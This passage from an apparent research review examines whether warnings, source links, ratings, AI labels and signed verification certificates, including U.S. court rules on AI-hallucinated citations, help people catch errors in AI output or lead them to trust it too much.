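The review counts few studies that examined verification, and even that count is too high. It includes an experiment on descriptions of AI failures, discussed below, that recorded whether people gave the right answer but not whether they looked anything up.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a newer experiment, directly tracked whether people checked a chatbot's answers. It gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search, or go anywhere else online. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

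Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 54, about a quarter, checked some answers but not others. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check, and so were people who thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

The experiment didn't include a warning, but its results suggest that a notice could lead some people who never check answers to check all of them. That would help if checking took little time or effort, but the notice wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. People who already check everything wouldn't benefit from it.

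Checking didn't guarantee a better answer either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools did somewhat better. (These are correlations, and participants knew that the extension was recording them, so they probably checked more than they would at home.)

### Sources and contradictions

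If people rarely know which answers to check, making every answer easier to check may help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by adding links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both, and some with neither.

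The first two columns of results show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how often they would be right overall if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall, Theta 50% accurate | Right overall, Theta 90% accurate |
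|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and may have raised agreement with right ones, though that rise wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant, so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations didn't do.

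A link lets people check an answer with a click and a little reading. People with sources but no explanation spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers than people with neither, but only about 11 seconds longer on right ones. Some wrote that the links conflicted with the answer and that they had relied on the links instead. A link to the policy's paragraph on discounts would help the airline passenger in the same way, although she would still have to open it.

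Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. So nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still ended up with Theta's wrong answer. Clicking was voluntary, and more careful people may have clicked more, so the sources may not account for all of the gain.

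The links in this experiment all worked and mostly led to accurate pages, but real systems sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Kim and colleagues warn that such links might make a bad answer look more trustworthy, which is a serious risk when most people never open the links.

The best format also depends on how accurate the AI is. At 50% accuracy, people did best with sources alone. At 90%, the best format would be sources and an explanation, because the explanation persuades people to accept more of the right answers, but they would do even better by agreeing with the AI every time.

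People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted the answer (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did this. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Spotting such an error takes almost no effort because the evidence is already on the screen. However, the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed in other ways.

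Kim and colleagues propose software that would look for contradictions already in an AI system's answer and highlight them. This would give users a reason to doubt that particular answer.

### Warnings about known weaknesses

Developers often know that a system is bad at certain things before they can fix it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling users about these weaknesses helps them. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a warning, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time", on the kinds of items the AI handled badly.

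Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one weak category and one of five in another. The warnings appeared on the 10 items in the weak categories, and the AI got seven of those wrong. This made a warning far more informative than a notice on all 30 items, of which the AI got eight wrong.

The warning helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often mixed up. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answer did significantly worse because they trusted it. People who also saw the warning did about as well as those working alone. They already had the skill to correct the AI's mistake and only needed to know when to use it.

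Elsewhere the results were weaker than summaries of the study suggest, including Blanchard and colleagues' statement that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains. People who had the AI with warnings were significantly more accurate overall than people without AI in two of the three tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI without warnings. The second comparison is the one that matters for a disclosure rule, since the users it covers already have the AI. However, with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

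In the fake-review task, participants did not make full use of the warnings. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who learned that the AI was right only 20% of the time on a certain kind of review could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Doing this on the 10 flagged reviews and following the AI on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30. The AI alone scored 22, and participants averaged less than that even with the warnings. They improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review, which suggests that they needed time to work out what the numbers meant.

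These warnings didn't significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. With the woodpeckers, decisions improved with little change in trust, roughly the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found with flattery. Anyone choosing between the warnings by surveying users only about trust would have picked the wrong one.

#### Pointing at the wrong words

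A specific warning helps only if it marks the items that are likely to be wrong. Another aid that Bo and colleagues tested highlighted words in red or pink where the language model had been less certain which word to write next. Such highlights can flag a correct statement because it could be phrased in several ways, and miss a false statement if the model was certain of the wording.

On the logic questions, highlighting reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 56% to 38%. It also seemed to reduce the share of good advice they followed, from 66% to 52%, though that drop could be due to chance. These figures imply that people's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) rose only from 0.26 to about 0.36, so most of the effect came from people trusting the advice less in general. On the jars, people were significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full. They also rated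 the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and took longer to read it.

### Ratings of whole systems

In the simulated market of Erlei and colleagues, ratings indicated which systems were likely to be bad, but not which answers were wrong. Participants with ratings got more answers right, unless nearly all the systems were bad, without handing over more or fewer decisions.

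The ratings helped because they were easy to act on. A participant who saw a low rating could pick another system from the same screen without penalty. When three of the ten systems in the market were bad, participants avoided the bad ones about as well as the ratings allowed. As bad systems became more common and more of them had misleadingly high ratings, participants used the ratings less effectively.

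Experience was a poor substitute for ratings. Participants made 30 decisions and learned after each one whether it had been right. Those without ratings still overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't significantly improve. This weakens the argument that people will learn how far to trust AI just by using it, particularly since real users seldom get such quick and reliable feedback.

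Even the people who knew for certain which system was good kept many decisions for themselves, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust as possible reasons, none of which a better rating would fix.

Ratings also require someone to measure accuracy on the user's kind of task. Developers can do this for a system that classifies skin images by testing it on images with known diagnoses. It is much harder for a general chatbot, which may be excellent at explaining contracts but poor at quoting them. The airline passenger has only one assistant to ask, so a low rating would give her a reason to look up the policy herself, and a link would let her do that faster.

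## Does having to certify that AI output was checked lead people to check it?

Labels and notices leave the checking to the person who receives the material, whereas a verification certificate is meant to make the sender do it. If that works, the judge with twelve citations benefits even without reading the certificate, because the lawyer will have removed any invented cases before filing.

Courts are the best place to look for this effect, because anyone with a legal database can usually find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists, and American judges have required certificates about AI since 2023. But nobody seems to have measured whether lawyers who must sign one check more citations than lawyers who don't. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from accounting, tax and surgery.

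### From one judge's order to statewide rules

In May 2023, the New York Times reported that a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had used ChatGPT for research and that the resulting brief cited cases that didn't exist. Three days later, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in northern Texas issued the first order on AI use in court filings. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces his order and several that followed within days. Starr required everyone who appeared before him to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. They signed at the start of the case, so they were making a promise about briefs they had not yet written.

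Judge Baylson in Pennsylvania told parties to disclose any use of AI, generative or not, and to certify that they had verified every citation. Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Illinois asked parties to disclose which AI tool they had used and how. He did not ask for a separate certification because he already treated the signature on a filing as a promise that the signer had read the cases it cited.

By February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges had signed 23 such orders, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. By the end of 2025, at least 300 judges had adopted orders or local rules, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). The orders differ a lot. In an April 2026 survey of them, the lawyer Michelle Yeary describes a New York judge who wants a detailed account of how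 lawyers verified each authority, a California judge who wants lawyers to keep records of their prompts, and an Ohio judge who bans almost all AI for preparing filings.

Some courts later withdrew their orders or dropped proposed ones. Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order* reported that Fuentes withdrew his after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a certificate stating either that no generative AI had drafted the document or that a human had reviewed what it wrote (text in Strench, 2023). The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers commented on it.

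In April 2026, Judge Nina Wang rejected a challenge to her own order requiring an AI certificate. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* had argued that the requirement violated his freedom of speech, among other rights, which Wang found "without merit". *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agreed with her, noting that courts already require lawyers to state such things as a brief's word count. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and it doesn't address whether requiring disclosure does any good.

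Several recent rules focus less on AI use than on whether citations are accurate. Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court adopted this wording mainly to replace varying local orders on AI disclosure and certification, according to National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). The statewide rule does not require lawyers to mention AI. However, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires every filing in the federal court in Orlando to state whether AI helped prepare it.

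In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, went further than any other federal appeals court. Its new rule requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. From 1 January 2027, the court can respond to a violation by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document, or dismissing the appeal.

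### Disclosure, certification and liability

These rules can impose three duties on lawyers that people often confuse: disclosing that AI was used, certifying that somebody checked the citations, and taking responsibility for errors, whatever tool produced them. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposed the last duty on lawyers in federal civil cases long before ChatGPT. A lawyer or unrepresented party who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

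Three imaginary lawyers show how the duties come apart.

| What the lawyer did | Disclose AI use | Certify the citations | Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI, said so, and filed an invented case without looking it up | Complied | Violated | Violated |
| Used no AI, but copied an invented case from a colleague's memo without looking it up | Nothing to disclose | Violated if the certificate covers every filing | Violated |
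| Used AI and checked everything, but forgot to say so | Violated | Complied | Complied |

On its own, a disclosure rule catches only the lawyer whose brief is fine.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. Wang's (2025) *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* offers two sample certificates. In the one for AI-assisted filings, counsel certifies that they manually reviewed all cited authority. In the one for other filings, counsel certifies only that AI was not used to draft the document, and so makes no new promise about the citations. Florida's wording closes this gap because it applies to every signer. It also describes the citations themselves rather than the work of checking them, so if a cited case does not exist, the judge can tell that the statement was false without investigating what checking was done.

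A rule that depends on "AI use" is also getting harder to apply because the standard research databases now include AI. The federal court in western North Carolina requires lawyers to certify that they did no research with AI, but exempts AI embedded in traditional research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. But the court does require a lawyer or paralegal to check every citation, whatever its source.

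### Have certificates failed?

Critics often argue that certificates don't work because fake citations keep increasing. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) concludes that "disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working", since courts and opposing lawyers had caught over 1,500 instances in the United States in three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. (The total may be a worldwide one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases at the start of the same month.)

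Most such numbers come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. By October 2026 it listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year, according to Demir. These cases prove that certificates haven't eliminated the problem. But they can't show whether certificates have reduced it, because the number of caught cases depends on several things at once:

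*caught cases = filings × share that use AI × share of those with a fake citation × share of fakes that somebody catches*

A certificate is supposed to lower the third of these numbers, but changes in the others can easily hide its effect. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings a year, and the share that use AI grows from 1% to 18%. Judges also learn to look for fakes, so the share they catch rises from half to two-thirds.

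| | Filings that use AI | Filings with a fake citation | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 5 |
| 2026, no certificate | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 120 |
| 2026, with a certificate that halves the error rate | 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 60 |

In this example, the certificate prevents 90 bad filings a year, yet the number of caught cases rises twelvefold. A certificate might also raise that number directly by helping people catch fakes. Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' certificates carefully and use them to challenge filings.

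AI use in court filings has grown. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analyzes about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterward. Complaints by these plaintiffs that look AI-written contain more citations than their other complaints, so each has more chances to include a fake one. About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The number of cases in the database could therefore rise even if every American lawyer became more careful.

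Greater AI use probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). That leaves about 70 for 2023 and 2024 combined, compared with 1,264 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The number of caught cases seems to have grown faster than the amount of AI text in complaints. Either AI users became more careless, or courts became much better at catching and reporting them. We can't determine which from the database, because Charlotin states that it doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in filings.

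It is unclear whether the numbers are still rising. Henderson reports that Charlotin found a worldwide decrease in 2026, and attributes it to greater awareness and better language models. This seems inconsistent with the yearly totals unless he means a fall within the year. Cases added late could also make the numbers appear to fall when they haven't. By October 2026 the database listed 939 matters from before 2026, about 230 more than it had held at the end of 2025, so counts for the most recent months are probably too low.

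*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. A fall in the number of cases wouldn't prove that certificates work, for the same reasons that a rise doesn't prove they fail.

To judge whether certificates work, researchers would need to compare the rate of fake citations in courts that require certificates with the rate in similar courts that don't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or even a count of how many of the 2,203 matters involved a signed certificate. A crude comparison could mislead, because a judge who has just dealt with a fake citation is probably more likely to require certificates.

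### Signed assurances outside the courts

#### Executives and their accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every American public company to certify that they have reviewed its financial reports and that, to their knowledge, the reports contain no material falsehoods. A willfully false certification can bring a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

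Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act companies did less to boost reported profits through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward or cutting research. The accounts may have become more accurate while some companies became worse run. These changes can't all be attributed to the certificate, because the same law created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse.

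The words "to their knowledge" also allow signers to plead ignorance. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial over these certificates, after he argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. A senior lawyer who signs for a junior colleague's research could make a similar excuse, unless the rule makes the signer responsible for whether the cited cases exist.

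#### Honesty oaths

For several years, the best-known evidence on signatures was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which reported that people told the truth more often if they signed an honesty statement before filling in a form rather than after. In its field study, car insurance customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which would have raised their premiums. On that evidence, Judge Starr's certificate at the start of a case would have looked well designed.

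Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included the original researchers, could not replicate the finding. They found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a 1,235-person direct repeat of one laboratory experiment. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the original paper.

Later work suggests that some oaths do help. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played a game in which they could cheat on a tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best.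 So a court can't assume that its own wording will work.

Honesty declarations have had less effect on real taxpayers. In *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (2017), Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues describe a trial with 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala, some of whom had to complete an honesty declaration just before they filed online. Neither the declaration nor any other message tested changed the average amount of tax declared.

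All these studies concern people who know the truth and may decide to lie about it. A lawyer who files an invented case usually doesn't know it is invented. An oath might make that lawyer check, but only if signing without checking feels like a lie. Someone who trusts ChatGPT may think a quick read-through counts as a review.

#### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists are a closer comparison, because they are meant to prevent oversights, not lies. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced a checklist. Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt one and, from 2010, made them publicly report how often they used it.

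*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days or in hospital | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
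| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The interval for deaths includes a fall of up to a fifth, which would be a worthwhile benefit, but excludes anything like the halving in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose own records showed 100% compliance. None of the surgical teams completed every item.

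In South Carolina hospitals that chose to go through a full training program with the checklist, the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while the rate at other hospitals in the state rose slightly (Haynes and colleagues, 2017). Those hospitals volunteered, so they may have been improving anyway. Still, the contrast with Ontario suggests that a mandate can get people to complete the paperwork without making the checks a habit. A court that only counted lawyers' certificates would learn as little as Ontario did from its compliance reports.

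### What a certificate could add to Rule 11

Grossman and colleagues argue that AI certificates are redundant because Rule 11 and professional ethics already forbid lawyers to cite cases they haven't checked. If the penalties for breaking those rules don't deter someone, they doubt that an order requiring a certificate will. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that Colorado needed no special AI rule to suspend a lawyer in 2023 for filing fictitious case citations from ChatGPT.

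The suspension shows that courts can punish fake citations under the old rules, but some lawyers may not know those rules. Magistrate Judge Kang told Law360 that lawyers kept claiming they hadn't known AI could invent cases, and he saw his order as a way to teach them. A well-timed reminder can work, as the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done for logic questions. By late 2026, though, few lawyers can still be unaware of the danger. Grossman predicted in early 2024 that fake citations would disappear as lawyers learned about AI's limits. They haven't, so ignorance probably wasn't the only cause.

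The case for a reminder is much stronger for people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. A reminder would stay useful because there will always be new first-time filers. Even Grossman and colleagues favor a public notice about AI for people without lawyers and see no problem with requiring them to disclose AI help. They also note that these litigants may not have access to the paid databases that lawyers use. A certificate requiring them to verify the cases they cite is of little use unless it also lists where to look up cases for free.

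A certificate can also make liability clearer. Florida's rule lists the possible sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, to remove any doubt that the court can impose them. But a new certificate gives lawyers more reason to avoid penalties only if it makes those penalties larger or more likely. Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600, the brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake case, and the court catches half of all fakes. If the fine is $500, which one Connecticut lawyer paid in 2025, the expected fine for not checking is $12.50. If it is $60,000, roughly the largest fine that National Law Review mentions, the expected fine is $1,500. Lawyers also risk embarrassment and lost clients, which probably worry most of them more than the smaller fine does.

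Rodriguez (2026) reaches a similar view after reviewing Rule 11 decisions on AI hallucinations. Judges have been inconsistent, the sanctions haven't deterred lawyers, and some lawyers have a financial incentive to skip the checks. Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11 itself. If Rodriguez is right, an unenforced certificate would have the same weakness as the signature that lawyers already give.

Certification can also become routine. Judge Wang requires her certificate in every filing, which would include a two-page request for more time that cites no cases. Lawyers who paste the same sentence into dozens of such documents will probably stop thinking about it by the time they file one where it matters. The New York judge who asks for a description of each step makes routine signing harder, since the lawyer has to write something specific, but lawyers could soon have a standard paragraph for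 that too, or ask ChatGPT to write one.

Certificates can also discourage useful work. Grossman told Law360 that lawyers who must save every prompt are likely to conclude, "Just don't use it." Grimm, a retired federal judge, warned that lawyers who practice in several courts will make mistakes when every judge has a different order. A single statewide rule like Florida's largely avoids both problems.

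Other critics think certificates require too little. When the Fifth Circuit invited comments on its proposal, one law firm's internal email, published by Courthouse News (2024), called it "almost worse than no policy at all". Under the proposal, a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and a first-year associate confirm the citations. Williams adds that a checker can look up every case cited in a brief, but would have to redo the research to find a controlling case that the AI left out.

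### Links instead of signatures

Some lawyers want courts to require evidence that cited cases exist, not just a promise. A proposal in National Law Review would make lawyers link every citation in an electronic filing to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would find no page for it. The links would also make checking easier for the judge and anyone else reading the brief, who could open each real case with a click. New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require such links since 2020.

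Requiring a link to each cited case fits the evidence better than requiring another signature. The lawyer has to do something specific for each case, and anyone can see when a link is broken. Software could test all twelve links in seconds. Kim and colleagues also found that links helped people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even though most people never clicked them.

The proposal, however, exempts people without lawyers, who account for about 60% of the American cases, unless the court orders otherwise. It also can't stop lawyers from misusing real cases. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir describes, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Links would make those errors quicker to find, but someone would still have to read the case.

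*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* proposes a more demanding rule. Lawyers would file a copy of every case they cite, and the court's filing system would reject any document with a citation that lacked a matching copy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, however, lawyers ordered to produce the invented cases they had cited filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up. A system that only matched names to attachments would have accepted those opinions, contrary to the article's argument that an invented case could never pass because it has no text.

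A court could avoid this by checking citations against a legal database itself whenever someone uploads a document. That would cover people without lawyers and wouldn't require anyone to sign anything. Software can easily check whether a case exists, but it is less reliable at judging what the case holds. Demir gave ten AI models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the cited case supported. When none of the options was correct, the six ordinary language models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious of the four specialized models did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the items that did have a correct answer. Most of the models were cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so better ones may make fewer mistakes. A court could use the models tested to flag doubtful citations for a clerk to read, but it couldn't safely reject a brief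 based only on their output.

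## When does a disclosure make people trust too much?

A judge who reads that a lawyer has verified every citation may stop looking them up, which is safe only if the lawyer's check was thorough.

A disclosure can raise trust without raising quality. Readers may take it as a sign of competence, for example by assuming that an AI summary must draw on thousands of reviews, or as proof that someone has already checked the material.

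### Disclosure as a sign of competence

In the die-roll experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less, even when they followed it. By contrast, *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found in a field study and five experiments on blogs that disclosing a conflict made readers trust the blogger more.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people aged 18 to 24 read a post by a popular blogger, Carly, on how to make a small space seem bigger. The post praised Apartment Guide, a website for finding rentals. For some readers, a line in larger, bold type added that Apartment Guide had sponsored the post and paid Carly to review the site.

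Readers who saw this line were more willing to share the post, click through to the site and take Carly's advice. They also trusted her expertise more, perhaps because they assumed a company would pay only someone who knew the subject. Fewer than half of them could recall the disclosure afterward, which suggests they had barely thought about it. Readers saw Carly as more biased only when the researchers asked them to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. Doing so also made the post less persuasive to them, though often still at least as persuasive as it was with no disclosure.

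The experiments didn't test whether Apartment Guide was good, so they can't show how many readers made a mistake. But these readers gave the praise more weight when they learned of a payment, which is normally a reason to discount praise.

Something similar happened when surgeons admitted a bias toward surgery. Sah and two other researchers studied more than 250 recorded consultations with men who had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar five-year death rates. Of the patients whose surgeons admitted the bias, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. The gap was much smaller in a randomized experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Surgery was chosen by 74% of those who heard the disclosure and 65% of those who didn't. In the disclosure, the actor also said that he knew more about surgery than radiation. This was a direct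 claim to expertise as well as an admission that he knew less about radiation, but the men don't seem to have given the admission much weight.

An AI label probably suggests competence only where people expect AI to be good at the task. British readers rated a news article lower when it was labeled as written by ChatGPT, but they might well trust AI to read several hundred customer reviews and report what most of them say.

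#### The car marketplace

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested labels on review summaries in a large online car marketplace in Asia. From November 2024 to August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven versions of the product page. One had no summary. The other six had a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and that was labeled "AI-Generated", labeled "Human Editor-Generated" or left unlabeled. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and shoppers could request an appointment with a dealer before deciding whether to buy.

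The table compares each summary with an unlabeled one that listed both strengths and weaknesses. A positive number means shoppers were more likely to take the step, and † marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | −0.019 | 0.085 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 0.089† | −0.204† |
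| Strengths only | None | 0.041† | 0.040 |
| Strengths only | Human | 0.031 | 0.129† |
| Strengths only | AI | −0.007 | 0.057 |

When a balanced summary carried an AI label, more shoppers made appointments but fewer bought the car. Based on a statistical model, for a shopper at the trial's average rates, the label raised the estimated chance of an appointment about a particular car from about 2.6% to 3.2% and cut the estimated chance of a purchase from about 0.1% to 0.05%. The true drop in purchases could plausibly be anything from a quarter to two-thirds, because there were only 38 purchases with the labeled summary and 70 with the unlabeled one.

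Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believed everything in the summary because they thought the AI had systematically processed a large number of reviews. In their account, the strengths made the car seem worth a closer look, but the weaknesses mattered more once shoppers had to commit $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this account. However, the account is an inference, since the trial offers no direct evidence of what shoppers thought.

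If an AI label makes praise more believable, it should also have increased appointments among shoppers who saw strengths-only summaries, but they made slightly fewer with the label than without it (−0.007 compared with 0.041). Shoppers who saw the balanced summary may have made appointments to ask about the weaknesses, which is also part of Choi and colleagues' explanation. If so, the label led people to check, which doesn't suggest that they trusted too much.

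Nobody measured whether buyers chose better. Choi and colleagues warn that labeling mandates could hurt "platform economics", but a lost sale isn't always bad for the buyer. A shopper who gave up on a car after reading that it was hard to park may have avoided an expensive mistake or missed a car that would have suited them. The result for strengths-only summaries with the human label is more worrying for buyers, because these summaries produced the largest rise in purchases and left out the car's faults.

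### Study materials that a tutor had checked

A mark reading "checked" gives people a much better reason to trust something than one that only identifies who or what made it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a British university course that used such a mark on AI study materials.

In the second half of the first-year economics course, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads, to make a podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide each week. A graduate teaching assistant, who also taught the students' tutorials, checked everything against the course materials and redid whatever was vague or didn't match. Students then received the materials with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the teaching assistant's name.

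A research assistant took notes on conversations with 36 of the students. Many had been suspicious of the materials until they noticed the label, and some then relaxed. One said the label let them focus on understanding "rather than fact-checking". Another said it had made them "more critical, not less", because they stopped asking whether the material was right and started asking deeper questions. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage with the materials but "did not end scrutiny". The evidence can't show how much less the students checked for themselves, because they all had access to the same labeled materials and nobody counted their checks.

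The students were probably right to relax, because the assistant had already found and corrected problems in the first drafts. Producing and checking each week's materials took about half an hour, whereas 85 students spending ten minutes each looking for errors would have used 14 hours in total. The students would also have been worse at finding errors. Dang and Nguyen point out that the students who know least about a subject are the least able to spot mistakes in it, so they have the most to gain when an expert checks first.

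The exam results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. In the half of the course with the AI materials, the number of students who scored below 60% fell from 20 out of 85 the year before to nine. In the other half, it rose from six to 16. The average mark in the half with the AI materials improved by 2.34 out of 50 relative to the other half, mostly among the weakest students. But about two-thirds of that improvement came from a fall in marks in the other half, as we would expect if students had moved their revision time to the half with podcasts. Even if the materials did help, the study can't separate the benefit of the check from the benefit of extra materials.

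Students' trust depended heavily on who had done the checking. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). A stranger's name might have reassured them much less.

### Certification marks for AI systems

Some marks apply to a whole AI system instead of a particular document. After an outside body audits the system, its maker can display a certification mark, much as food companies display an organic label. Like the ratings in the simulated market, such a mark can help people choose a system, but it can't help them spot the system's wrong answers.

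Several studies have found that certification marks raise trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that marks increased trust and willingness to use AI. The marks eased concerns about privacy and data protection more than concerns about the AI's performance.

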